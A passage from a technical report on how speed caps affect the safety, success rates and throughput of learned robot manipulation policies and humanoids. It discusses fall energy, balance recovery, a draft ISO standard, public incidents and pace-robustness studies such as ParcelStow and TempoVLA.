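| No held object tilted more than 15° in transport | 13.4% | 46.9% | 1.2 s / 2.9 s | Small |
| No contact between parts of the arm | 1.9% | 3.6% | 1.0 s / 0.4 s | Softer contact, but probably as frequent |

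As a robustness check, Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with a force limit of 500 N instead of 200 N. The share of successful episodes that were unsafe fell from 19.6 to 10.5 per cent in LIBERO and from 45.9 to 25.5 per cent in RoboCasa-365. In a brief impact, peak force is proportional to speed, so a 500 N blow would drop to 200 N at 40 per cent of the original speed. As a rough estimate, running at that speed might therefore remove a little under half of the unsafe successes.

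That estimate probably overstates how much the cap helps, because it treats every force violation as an impact. In RoboCasa-365, 70 per cent of the force violations lasted for at least two consecutive control steps, or a tenth of a second, which looks more like pressing. The simulator also blurs short force peaks, and a policy may behave differently when it runs slowly.

Some of the unsafe behaviour comes from the task itself. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a safety requirement. In other tasks, training can reduce unsafe behaviour. Fan and colleagues used their safety scores to retrain one policy on a set of LIBERO tasks, and its share of safe episodes rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent on average. This kind of training can discourage tilting and pushing, which a speed cap does not address, but it cannot guarantee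 that any given episode will be safe.

The results also partly carry over to hardware. In a small pilot with a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, although the team scored only two kinds of requirement. Fan and colleagues also describe OopsieVerse, another 2026 benchmark, which converts contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquid into damage scores. It covers heat and spills, which SafeVLA-Bench does not measure directly.

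### Why the other limits are harder to enforce

A safety controller can enforce a speed cap without identifying anything in the scene. Some other safeguards are nearly as simple to enforce. A 2 kg load held 0.8 m from the shoulder adds about 16 N·m to the torque at that joint, so a controller can detect an excessive load without a camera. A mechanical tool changer can be built to accept only approved tools. But a rule against handing medicine to children works only if the robot recognises both the medicine and the child.

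Jindal and colleagues tested this kind of recognition. They gave AI models a physical limit in words, such as a maximum payload of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that met the limit. Across 164 pairs of limits and pictures, the models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. They did better when they had more time to reason. The models date from September 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones, which may well make fewer mistakes.

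Even a much better model would be less reliable than a safety-rated speed monitor. If a model misjudged one object in a thousand and the robot handled a hundred objects a day, it would make a mistake about every ten days. The monitor may fail once in a million hours. This difference is a good reason to use a speed cap even where other hazards matter more, and to prefer locked cupboards and approved tools to rules that depend on the policy's own judgement.

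### Humanoid falls

Speed limits sometimes fail because of bad software or wrong settings. They can also fail on a humanoid because its motors do not control all of its motion. Once it begins to topple, gravity can accelerate it past the limit set in its controller.

Take a humanoid that weighs 80 kg. Walking at 0.25 m/s, it has a kinetic energy of

½ × 80 × 0.25² = 2.5 J

If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, gravity releases

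80 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 630 J

The fall releases about 630 joules, roughly 250 times the energy of the robot's forward motion at the capped speed. The robot would have to run at 4 m/s to carry that much energy in its forward motion. A person under it would not absorb all 630 joules, because the floor and the robot's own structure take a share. But if a stiff robot 1.7 m tall tips over about its feet, its head is moving at 4.5 m/s when it reaches the height of a child one metre tall, and at about 7 m/s when it reaches the floor.

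The same stiff robot also falls quickly, taking about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor from a lean of 5 degrees. The average operator in the Japanese experiment took 0.53 seconds to react to a surprise, which would leave about 0.7 seconds to get clear, but the slow operator would still be reacting when the robot landed.

### Why a balancing robot may need fast steps

A low cap can cause the fall in the first place. A common simplified model of walking treats the robot as a single mass at height h above the floor, balanced on weightless legs. Its characteristic time is

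T = √(h/g)

which is 0.30 seconds for a mass 0.9 m up. If a push sets the mass moving at speed v, the robot can come to rest only by putting its weight on a point v × T ahead of the mass, which researchers call the capture point.

Suppose a shove sets the robot moving at 0.6 m/s. The capture point is then 18 cm ahead of its ankles. If its feet extend only 12 cm forward, the point lies 6 cm beyond its toes and the robot has to take a step. The gap grows while the foot is in the air:

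d(t) = d₀ e^(t/T)

Here d₀ is the initial gap of 6 cm. The stepping foot has to cover d(t) in time t. The average speed this requires, d(t)/t, is lowest when t equals T, and it is then

e × d₀/T ≈ 0.54 m/s

That is more than twice 250 mm/s. A real foot also has to lift, speed up and slow down, so its peak speed would be even higher. If a cap held the feet to 250 mm/s, a step could restore the robot's balance only when the capture point was less than 3 cm beyond its toes.

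To let a robot make fast recovery steps, an engineer can cap its walking speed and arm speed but not its leg speed. This leaves two heavy limbs without a cap. A fast step and a kick need similar leg speeds, so a simple speed monitor cannot distinguish them. Reducing a learned balance controller's commands to fit a cap is also risky, because the robot may have needed the full command to stay upright.

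Cutting the power is the usual last resort, but with a humanoid it makes matters worse. The robot "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint. A speed cap therefore holds whatever the policy commands only if the robot has a safe way to stop.

### How makers deal with falls

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot called 4NE1 that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), the same as the robot in the example. The company's founder, David Reger, told the newspaper that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The collapse releases about as much energy as a sideways fall, but the robot lands roughly where it stood, and its joints can absorb some of the energy as they fold. If enough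 of the other joints still work, that should protect someone standing a step away, though not a toddler at the robot's feet.

A robot that lowers itself when people are near has less far to fall. Digit 5, which the American company Agility Robotics introduced in September 2026, monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). For an 80 kg robot, a crouch that left the centre of mass only 0.3 m to fall would reduce the energy of the fall from 630 to about 235 joules. The robot must finish crouching before the person is within reach, so it has to detect them early. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response varies with the kind of human presence the robot detects. A perception error could therefore disable the protection.

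Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate, a Californian start-up, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in a wheeled base. "It will not fall," its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the *Journal*. The physics mostly supports him. If the centre of mass is 0.4 m high and 0.3 m from the edge of the wheelbase, the robot starts to tip only when it brakes harder than

9.81 × 0.3/0.4 ≈ 7.4 m/s²

A heavy box held overhead could double the height of the robot's centre of mass and halve that figure, so the claim holds only if load, reach and braking are also limited. Still, a wheeled robot can usually cut its power safely, which restores much of the value of a speed cap.

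The American company Cobot also makes robots with wheels, and they move at walking speed. Brad Porter, its chief executive, told the newspaper that the company does not need to put much energy into the space around people. But walking speed is fast compared with the limits for arms. An 80 kg robot moving at 1.4 m/s has 78 joules of kinetic energy, about 31 times as much as at 250 mm/s.

### The standard for balancing robots

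ISO 25785-1, the planned safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively, is still at an early stage. The comment period on a working draft closed on 21 June 2025 (ISO, 2025). By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft and had begun consulting the committee. A public enquiry and a final approval stage normally follow. ISO's experts still expect to publish the standard by mid-2028, which Carole Franklin of A3 called fast for such work, ZDNet Korea reported. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

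The draft excludes many of the hard cases. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover hazards from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, so it would not address a robot that pours the wrong chemical at a safe speed. It also excludes robots whose travel is solely under an operator's control. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating the robots the draft covers into a workplace.

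A standard for walking robots came out in 2026. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes its tests of how well legged service robots, both humanoids and robot dogs, handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. Buyers could use the results to compare how steady the robots are. But the standard concerns performance, so passing the tests does not show that a robot's falls are safe.

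Humanoid robots may be in use before the safety rules for them are ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

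### Humanoids near the public in 2026

The case for a speed cap also assumes that the engineer has set the limit low enough. How low that is for a factory arm depends mainly on forces and distances. But a robot that dances or fights for an audience may be unable to perform at a speed low enough to protect a bystander.

In March 2026, a video from a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, showed a humanoid robot dancing beside diners and then pounding a table, sending chopsticks and condiments flying. The robot carried on for another minute while staff tried to restrain it, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) describes three employees struggling with it while one repeatedly tried to shut it off through an app. Nobody was hurt, and Haidilao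 denied that the robot had malfunctioned, saying staff had moved it closer to the table than usual at a guest's request.

A cap of 250 mm/s would have softened the blows to the table, but the robot could hardly have danced at that speed, and a slow arm can still tip over a pot of boiling broth. A minimum clearance around the robot would have addressed the cause that Haidilao gave. A stop button would have shortened the episode. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, quotes a viewer who asked why the robot had no large red stop button on its back. On a robot that balances actively, though, the button must do something safer than cut the power, because the robot could fall.

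A more serious case followed in Xinjiang, in western China. A humanoid robot, apparently a Unitree G1, was giving a martial arts demonstration when its roundhouse kick hit a small child in the stomach. The child doubled over but was not seriously hurt, according to local reports cited in *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (Mandiner, 2026). Engineers maintained that the robot had worked "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

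If the robot's foot has an effective mass of 3 kg, the collision model's limit for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen is about 1.3 m/s. A martial arts kick is probably much faster, and the model has no values for children. A cap at that level would have made the blow much milder, but it would also have spoiled the performance. Mandiner suggests keeping spectators at a proper distance instead. If the engineers are right, the kick was planned and the child's position was unexpected, so a better policy might not have helped either.

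In August, a Chinese robot training for a competition slammed into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026). A lower speed would have reduced the energy of the impact with the wall, but not the energy of the fall. Jacobs also mentions a robot in Macau that police escorted away after it startled an elderly woman without injuring her. A speed cap might have made that robot less alarming, but its presence alone may have frightened her.

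Humanoid makers told the *Journal* in 2026 that they knew of no humanoid robot that had seriously hurt or killed anyone. This is only weak evidence that the robots are safe around people, because many of them still work behind barriers. For example, Agility's robots at one car parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

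## What running slower or faster does to a learned policy

A policy learns from examples that have a certain pace, so a binding speed cap, one lower than the speed the policy would otherwise use, can put the robot in situations that its training data don't contain. The policy may then fail at a task it does well at normal speed. It may also make wrong movements more often, although each one does less harm.

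Researchers describe pace with a speedup factor, r, the execution speed divided by the normal speed. At r = 0.5, the robot runs at half speed.

### What changes with the pace

Many policies take joint speeds as input, and others can infer speed from successive images. Suppose an arm in the demonstrations always crosses the middle of the bench at 500 mm/s, and moves at 250 mm/s only when it sets off or slows down to grasp something. Under a cap of 250 mm/s, the arm crosses the middle at a speed that appears in the training data only near the start and end of a movement. A network that has learned to associate low speed with grasping may start lowering the gripper too early.

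A speed cap can also disrupt the timing within an action chunk. Suppose a chunk moves the arm at 500 mm/s for 0.8 seconds and then closes the gripper. If a cap halves the arm's speed but leaves the gripper command at 0.8 seconds, the fingers close 20 cm short of the object. Slowing the whole chunk, including the gripper command, avoids this.

An arm also trails behind its commanded position, and the gap grows with speed. With a lag of 0.1 seconds, the gap is 5 cm at 500 mm/s and 2.5 cm at 250 mm/s. People who demonstrate a task by remote control learn to compensate, for example by steering past a corner that the arm would otherwise cut. The recorded commands contain that compensation, so a slower arm, which follows them more closely, swings wider than it did in the demonstration. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training the policy on the positions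 the arm actually reached. Using the commanded positions instead made the success rate drop by 55 per cent in a fast simulated task, fitting a square nut over a peg.

Contact forces change as well. Suppose each command sets a target relative to the arm's current position, and the software slows the robot by halving every step. With the spring-like control from the earlier example, halving a 20 mm step to 10 mm reduces the pull on the arm from 10 N to 5 N, so a drawer that needs 8 N to start sliding stays shut.

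Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *TempoVLA*, measured the combined effect of such physical changes without running a policy. They replayed 800 recorded demonstrations from the LIBERO simulator at different speeds. At normal speed 97.6 per cent succeeded, compared with 83.0 per cent at half speed and 67.5 per cent at double speed. The total commanded motion was practically identical, so the extra failures probably came from how the controller and the objects responded to smaller or larger steps.

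### Commands that the arm cannot carry out

Robot controllers already limit how far the arm can move in one control period, which works much like a speed cap. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, studied this limit in simulations of a Panda arm, where it was 50 mm per axis in a twentieth of a second, or 1 m/s. When a command exceeds the limit, the controller truncates it, so the arm doesn't reach the position that followed this command in the training data.

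The team sped up demonstrations of an arm moving a can by merging consecutive commands into larger ones, then trained new policies on the faster demonstrations. At 1.5 times the normal speed, 30 per cent of the merged commands exceeded the limit and the policy succeeded in 87 per cent of trials. At double speed, 60 per cent of the commands exceeded the limit and success fell to 60 per cent. At triple speed, 72 per cent exceeded it and success fell to 1 per cent.

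A cap of 250 mm/s would shrink the largest permitted step from 50 mm to 12.5 mm. The human demonstrators used between a third and two thirds of the 50 mm limit, or roughly 330 to 670 mm/s, so this cap would truncate many ordinary commands. Li and colleagues did not test a lower limit, and the collapse they measured came from training on impossible commands, whereas a cap truncates the output of a policy that learned from possible ones. In both cases, though, the arm falls short of where the training data would put it.

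In another test, Li and colleagues changed the speed for a random stretch of 16 steps and recorded how far the arm strayed from its usual path. The success rate stayed near normal until the deviation reached a threshold of 40 to 90 mm, depending on the task and policy. Beyond that, it dropped to between 15 and 40 per cent and did not fall further. A cap may barely affect success while the arm stays within a few centimetres of its path, but reduce it sharply once the arm strays further. The clipped arm in the earlier example was 8 cm off its path, so it could already be over the threshold, which is another reason to prefer time scaling to clipping.

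### ParcelStow: one task at several speeds

In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) compared a learned policy with the expert it copied, running both at the same speeds. In their simulated task, ParcelStow, a humanoid with a fixed base and a five-fingered hand picks up a parcel about the size of a bar of soap. It turns the parcel by 90 degrees, carries it 33 cm and pushes it into an open-fronted box with 10 mm to spare on each side. The pick-up always takes the same time, so r changes only the pace of the later steps. A full cycle takes about 22 seconds at r = 0.5, 14 seconds at r = 1 and 10 seconds at r = 2.

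The expert is a scripted controller that follows the same path at every speed. The team recorded 300 of the expert's attempts at random speeds between r = 0.5 and r = 2, and trained several policies on the 297 successful ones. Each policy received the joint positions and speeds, the parcel's position, the fingertip forces and the value of r. The expert and the policies then attempted the task 100 times at each speed, from the same starting positions.

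The best learner was an Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) network, a common design that outputs several commands at a time. The contact force in the table is the median peak force between the expert's parcel and the box.

| r | Expert's success | Best learner's success | Contact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 84% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 91% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 84% | 53% | 5.7 |
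| 2.5 | 29% | 0% | 8.1 |

A test at normal speed would have found no difference between the expert and the learner. At r = 2, the learner failed 47 times and the expert 16 times. The learner left the parcel misaligned in the box in 35 of its failures, and the parcel jammed in another 10. The arm's joints peaked at about 11 per cent of their maximum speed and the hand at 0.38 m/s, so the motors were not the limit.

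The team also let each policy grasp the parcel and then moved the hand along the expert's path. At r = 2, the hand succeeded 95 times after the expert's grasps and 64 times after the best learner's, compared with 53 when the learner did the whole task. Replacing the learner's later commands closed only part of the gap with the expert. Slight differences in how the hand held the parcel may explain some of the rest, but the experiment could not isolate them.

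More data helped at normal speed (r = 1) but hardly at all at double speed (r = 2). As the number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 100 to 297, the success rate went from 27 to 44 to 100 per cent at r = 1, and from 46 to 44 to 53 per cent at r = 2. The network's random starting values also mattered. Two networks that differed from the best one only in these values succeeded in 70 and 62 per cent of trials at r = 1, and in 36 and 14 per cent at r = 2.

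The result at r = 0.5 is the most relevant to a speed cap. The expert never failed at half speed, while the learner failed in 16 of 100 trials. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, although the comparison uses only one trained network. Enwerem and colleagues do not explain it. One possible cause is that r = 0.5 is at the edge of the training range, so fewer demonstrations would be close to it. If speeds were drawn evenly, about 20 of the 297 demonstrations would be within 0.1 of r = 0.5, compared with about 40 within 0.1 of r = 1.

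Another possible cause is the number of steps in the task. After the pick-up, the policy issues about 390 commands at r = 1 and 780 at r = 0.5. In the pessimistic model of compounding errors from the first section, doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of bad ones.

This policy received r as an input and was trained on data that included half-speed demonstrations, so the study does not test a cap imposed on a policy trained at only one speed. It also covers only one simulated task, a tight insertion, which is probably more sensitive to pace than dropping an object into a bin. But it shows that including slow demonstrations in the training data does not guarantee good performance at low speed.

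A policy can also fail its task without moving dangerously. A misaligned parcel harms nobody, and ParcelStow doesn't simulate a person who could be hit. If slowing a policy mostly produces jams and misplaced objects, the cap makes the robot less useful but no less safe. If slowing it produces lunges, the cap loses some of its benefit. A success rate doesn't show which of these happened, so developers need to record what the arm does when it fails.

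### Slowing a policy that was not trained for it

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test of slowing a policy that was not prepared for it. Its filter, PACS, turns each action chunk into a path and checks whether the arm could hit a moving object nearby. If so, it slows or stops the arm along that path. The policies had learned from 200 human demonstrations per task, recorded without the filter.

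The team tested PACS in simulation on three tasks (lifting an object, moving a can and fitting a square nut), 100 times each, while a sphere moved across the table. The version of PACS that must stop the arm before any contact succeeded in 97, 80 and 30 per cent of trials. A control barrier function, which pushed the arm off its path to avoid the sphere, succeeded in 11, 0 and 0 per cent.

Another row of the results, labelled "off" (92, 83 and 34 per cent), apparently shows the same path-following controller without the safety filter. If so, the braking itself barely lowered the average, which was 70 per cent without the filter and 69 per cent with it. A different controller with no safety filter averaged 91 per cent, so following the path in this way may itself lower performance.

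Römer and colleagues designed the policies to tolerate braking. The policies received camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so that a slow or stationary arm would not be unfamiliar input. The ParcelStow policies did receive joint speeds, and braking might well disrupt policies of that kind. PACS also slows the arm only when an object is close, whereas a permanent cap would affect every fast movement. These results are therefore encouraging for occasional slowing but leave the effect of a constant cap uncertain.

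### What sped-up policies show about the phases of a task

Most research on changing a policy's pace aims to make it faster, because people demonstrate slowly by remote control and the policy copies their pace. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *SPEEDTUNING* that operators of a widely used remote-control rig need over 15 seconds to cut some tape and stick it on a box, which people do by hand in less than 5. Attempts to speed policies up are useful for designing speed caps because they show which parts of a task depend on speed.

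SAIL speeds up a policy while it runs. It uses a stiffer controller to reduce the arm's lag, keeps each new chunk of actions consistent with the previous one, and allows for the time the network needs to compute. It slows the arm when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the motion is complicated. Without these slowdowns, success on the precise tasks fell by up to 31 per cent.

*DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the demonstrations before training. An ordinary policy first generates many possible actions for each recorded moment. If the actions are nearly identical, the moment probably needs precision, and the method speeds it up only a little. If they vary widely, as they often do when the arm carries something through open air, the method speeds it up more.

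Li and colleagues use a simpler rule, which merges consecutive commands only while their sum stays within the controller's limit. The table compares policies at normal speed with sped-up ones. The speedup is the ratio of the times, or step counts, of successful trials.

| Method | Task | Success at normal speed | Success when sped up | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | Moving a can (simulated) | 97% | 92% | 3.0 |
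| SAIL | Square nut (simulated) | 83% | 86% | 1.2 |
| DemoSpeedup, ACT | Average of 11 simulated tasks | 77% | 82% | 2.1 |
| DemoSpeedup, ACT | Sorting bottles (real robot) | 29 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 2.8 |
| DemoSpeedup, diffusion policy | Handling kitchenware (real robot) | 19 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 1.6 |
| Re-timing | Moving a can (simulated) | 92% | 96% | 1.2 |
| Re-timing | Hanging a tool (simulated) | 16% | 24% | 1.6 |

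On real robots, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues compared SAIL only with a plain sped-up policy, over ten trials per task, so those results do not show how the speed itself affected success. SAIL succeeded more often on six of the seven tasks. The exception was wiping a board, where SAIL reached its highest speedup, 3.2 times the demonstration speed, but succeeded in 7 trials, compared with 9 for the plain policy. The team suspects that the stiff controller performed poorly during sustained contact.

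SpeedTuning leaves the original policy unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that chooses a speed for each chunk. The reward combines task success with a speed bonus. The method ran six tasks more than 2.4 times as fast as the original policy. Yuan and colleagues plot the success rates but don't give the values, and they call the rates high in one place and adequate in another. When a robot poured almonds, the network chose high speeds for opening the lid and picking up the can, slowed down to pour and sped up again to put the can back. When it took a tea bag out of a mug, the network chose twice the normal speed for grasping the tag and four times for throwing the bag away.

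All three methods slow the arm for grasping, aligning or pouring, and speed it up most when it moves through free space. Li and colleagues dispute part of this approach. In their can-moving task, the arm was already close to the controller's limit while travelling. Running the policy 1.25 times as fast hit that limit in three quarters of the travelling steps but in only 3 per cent of the steps near the object. When they sped up only the moments that DemoSpeedup would speed up, success was 34 points lower than when they sped up everything by a factor of 1.5. They used their own version of the method, on a different robot and controller, so the result does not refute the original experiments. Both findings make sense if travelling needs little precision but the arm can travel faster only when the controller is not already near its limit.

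This pattern favours a speed cap. Travelling is usually the fastest phase, so a cap slows it first, and small deviations matter least there. Grasping and insertion are often already slow enough to stay under the cap. But none of these three methods was tested below normal speed, so it is an assumption that a phase which tolerates faster motion also tolerates slower motion.

### Policies with a speed setting

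TempoVLA, a vision-language-action model with adjustable speed, covers slower motion as well as faster motion. The user sets the speed by adding a phrase such as "Perform the task at 0.5x speed" to the instruction. To create training data for a slower speed, the software splits each recorded command into smaller ones, so at half speed a 20 mm step becomes two 10 mm steps. For a higher speed, it merges steps.

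A version that Jing and colleagues trained at seven speeds succeeded in 95.0 per cent of LIBERO trials at half speed and 89.4 per cent at double speed. The same model trained only at normal speed scored 96.7 per cent. At half speed the policy did much better than the re-timed demonstrations it had learned from, only 83.0 per cent of which had worked when played back. Unlike a recording, a policy sees new images as it goes and can correct errors. The seven-speed version scored highest, 97.4 per cent, at a speed somewhat above normal, possibly because moderate speeding up removes pauses and hesitation in the demonstrations.

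*TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pace of an existing model without retraining it. It detects words about speed in the model's internal representation of the instruction, then scales the commands to suit each phase of the task. On LIBERO, this raised its measure of success at the requested tempo from 52.6 to 89.7 per cent.

A speed setting cannot replace a cap, because the policy can still produce a command that is too fast. In one test of TempoVLA, successful trials took an average of 197 steps at a setting of 0.75 and 151 steps at normal speed. That is close to the requested ratio, but an average does not limit the speed of any single movement. The setting is more useful with a cap, because an engineer can choose a value that keeps ordinary motion below the cap. The cap then rarely takes effect, and the policy mostly works at speeds it has practised.

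### Tasks that fail when the robot is slow

Slowing a robot does not slow the objects around it. Guo and colleagues measured the effect with a two-armed robot that had to pick up a scanner, grasp a bag from a moving conveyor belt, scan it and put it in a basket. They then doubled the belt's speed and tested the same policies again.

| Policy | Original belt speed | Double belt speed |
|---|---|---|
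| ACT, normal demonstrations | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| ACT, sped-up demonstrations | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Diffusion policy, normal demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Diffusion policy, sped-up demonstrations | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Relative to the belt, halving an arm's speed is much the same as doubling the belt's speed. A cap that halved the robot's speed could therefore do similar damage even with the belt at its original speed. A gripper capped at 250 mm/s cannot keep pace with a belt running at 300 mm/s. The simplest solution is to slow the belt too, if the rest of the production line allows it.

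A speed cap limits how far a robot can throw. An object released at speed v and an angle of 45 degrees travels a horizontal distance of v²/g if it lands at its release height. To throw something 1 m, the hand must reach about 3.1 m/s. Under a cap of 250 mm/s, the object would travel 6 mm. One of the SpeedTuning tasks includes throwing pieces of chicken onto a plate, and under this cap the robot would have to place them there instead.

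A slowed robot fails at catching because it runs out of time. A ball thrown from 3 m away at 45 degrees is in the air for about 0.8 seconds. Even if the robot knew at once where the ball would land, a hand capped at 250 mm/s could move only 20 cm to meet it. Swinging objects cause a milder version of the problem. A tea bag on a 10 cm string swings back and forth in about 0.6 seconds however slowly the arm moves, so a slow gripper may close after the tag has swung away.

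More training cannot remove these limits. If a task depends on fast motion, the engineer has to change the task or keep people far enough away for the robot to run without the speed cap.

### Preparing a policy for a cap

For other tasks, developers can prepare the policy for the speed cap. The most direct way is to demonstrate the task with the cap on, so that the recorded speeds, lags and contact forces match those of the capped robot. This requires new demonstrations, however, and if they later raise the cap and run the robot faster, the policy will again face conditions it was not trained on.

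Slow demonstrations may also be harder to learn from. Guo and colleagues argue that each action in them contains less information, and that the extra steps give errors more time to build up. When the task was to put a pen in a cup, an ACT policy succeeded in 16 of 30 trials when trained on the original demonstrations and 24 of 30 when trained on sped-up ones. Issuing fewer commands per second might help, because each step would then cover the same distance as before, but the robot would react more slowly to changes.

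A variant that takes less work is to slow down existing demonstrations in software, play them back and keep only those that still succeed. In the LIBERO test, 83 per cent still succeeded at half speed. On a real robot, each replay takes time and somebody has to reset the scene, so this is easiest in simulation.

Training a policy across a range of speeds lets operators change the cap without collecting new data. TempoVLA lost less than 2 percentage points at half speed compared with the model trained only at normal speed, but the ParcelStow learner failed 16 times in 100, while its expert never failed. The tasks and networks differ too much to say which result is more typical. It would be sensible to extend the training range well below the intended cap, so that the capped speed is not at the edge of the data.

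The remaining option is to slow the robot only in phases where it could hit somebody. A robot might carry objects slowly along the side of the bench where a person stands and work at its usual pace behind a screen. Most of the task then stays close to the training data, and the results from PACS suggest that slowing the robot along its intended path can leave its success rate almost unchanged. This works only if the system knows where people can be, and slow phases still need protection against trapping.

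For a robot with a permanent cap and a precise task, demonstrating under the cap is probably the safest choice. If the limit will change often, training across speeds is more practical, and a developer can combine it with slowing the robot only near people. Either way, the developer should test the policy with the cap on, since the ParcelStow learner had a perfect score at normal speed but failed some trials at half speed. The test need not be large. A policy with a true success rate of 84 per cent under the cap has only about a 3 per cent chance of completing 20 trials without a failure.

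## What a speed cap costs in throughput and usefulness

A policy that succeeds under a speed cap may still be too slow to be useful. The cap adds time to a task only when the policy would otherwise move faster than the limit.

The same speed cap can slow some parts of a task without affecting others. This table shows how long an arm takes to make a single straight move if it accelerates and brakes at 5 m/s².

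| Length of move | Top speed 1 m/s | Capped at 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.09 s | 0.09 s |
| 5 cm | 0.20 s | 0.25 s |
| 20 cm | 0.40 s | 0.85 s |
| 60 cm | 0.80 s | 2.45 s |

In a 1 cm move, the arm has to start braking before it reaches the 250 mm/s cap, so the cap has no effect. In a 60 cm move, the cap makes the arm take three times as long. The cap would therefore severely slow a robot that carries boxes across a bench, but would have little effect on one that mostly makes small adjustments.

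In ParcelStow, the simulated parcel task from the last section, the hand peaked at about 380 mm/s at double speed. If hand speed rises roughly in proportion to the speed multiplier r, the peak at normal speed is about 190 mm/s. A cap of 250 mm/s would then slow the robot only if someone tried to run it at more than about 1.3 times normal speed.

### Other reasons a learned robot is slow

Many robots that learn from data are slow for reasons unrelated to safety. Guo and colleagues mainly blame the slow demonstrations that the robots copy. They found that people with over 100 hours of practice still worked less fluently through a remotely controlled robot than with their own hands. The operators cannot see the whole scene or feel what the robot touches, the robot's arms differ from theirs, and the equipment adds a delay. They also note that researchers commonly speed up their demonstration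 videos by a factor of 2 to 10.

Training on sped-up demonstrations cut the average time for a bottle-sorting task from 57 to 20 seconds on the same robot, so the robot's own speed limits cannot have caused the original slowness.

If the arm waits for the network to compute each action chunk, a speed cap lengthens the motion but not the wait. Suppose each chunk contains one second of motion and takes 0.3 seconds to compute. A cap that halves the arm's speed raises the time per chunk from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds, an increase of 77 per cent rather than 100.

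Retries also take time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pushes cables into holes with less than a millimetre of clearance. When a force sensor detects that a cable is stuck, the robot pulls it back by 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again. A higher speed limit would save little time on such short movements.

An engineer can check whether the cap is slowing a task by recording how often the policy's commands exceed it. A more direct test is to run the same task with a higher cap and everyone out of the robot's reach. If the cycle time barely changes, raising the cap in normal operation would add almost no throughput.

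### Cycle time and output

A simple model divides the cycle time, the time for one complete repetition of the task, into a fixed part F and a part M that changes with speed:

T(r) = F + M/r

In ParcelStow, the part of each cycle that doesn't depend on speed (F) takes 6.3 seconds, and the part that does (M) takes 7.8 seconds. Halving the speed doubles only M, so a cycle takes 21.9 seconds instead of 14.1. If every attempt succeeds, output falls from 255 to 164 parcels an hour, a loss of 36 per cent rather than 50.

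A real speed cap would probably slow the task less than this, because it would lengthen only the movements that exceed it. Enwerem and colleagues stretched almost every phase after the pick-up, including pauses before and during insertion.

The loss also depends on the rest of the production line. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) compares collaborative robots held below 250 mm/s with a human arm that can reach 1,500 mm/s, and warns that the robot's long cycle time makes it hard to balance work between stations. It treats 250 mm/s as a requirement, which is probably stricter than the current standard, but the point about balance applies at any speed.

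Suppose a person supplies one parcel every 18 seconds to a robot with ParcelStow's timings. The robot can slow to two thirds of its normal speed without reducing the line's output, because its cycle then also takes 18 seconds. At half speed it becomes the bottleneck, and output falls by 18 per cent. A cap that slows the robot can therefore leave output unchanged if the robot would otherwise spend the time waiting.

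### Counting only successful attempts

For a learned policy, the success rate can change with speed, as the last section described. The number of completed parcels per hour is

3,600 × success rate / T(r)

The table applies this to the ParcelStow results for the scripted expert, the three ACT networks and a diffusion policy, another common type of learned policy.

| Controller | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
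|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 164 | 255 | 310 | 296 |
| ACT, best network | 138 | 255 | 285 | 187 |
| ACT, second network | – | 179 | 182 | 127 |
| ACT, third network | – | 158 | 138 | 49 |
| Diffusion policy | – | 174 | 229 | 191 |

None of the three was most productive at the fastest setting. The best ACT network completed the most parcels at 1.5 times normal speed and a third fewer at double speed. The expert's best speed is less certain because its results at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed are too close to distinguish with 100 trials each. The third network did best at normal speed, so two policies trained on the same data can have different best speeds.

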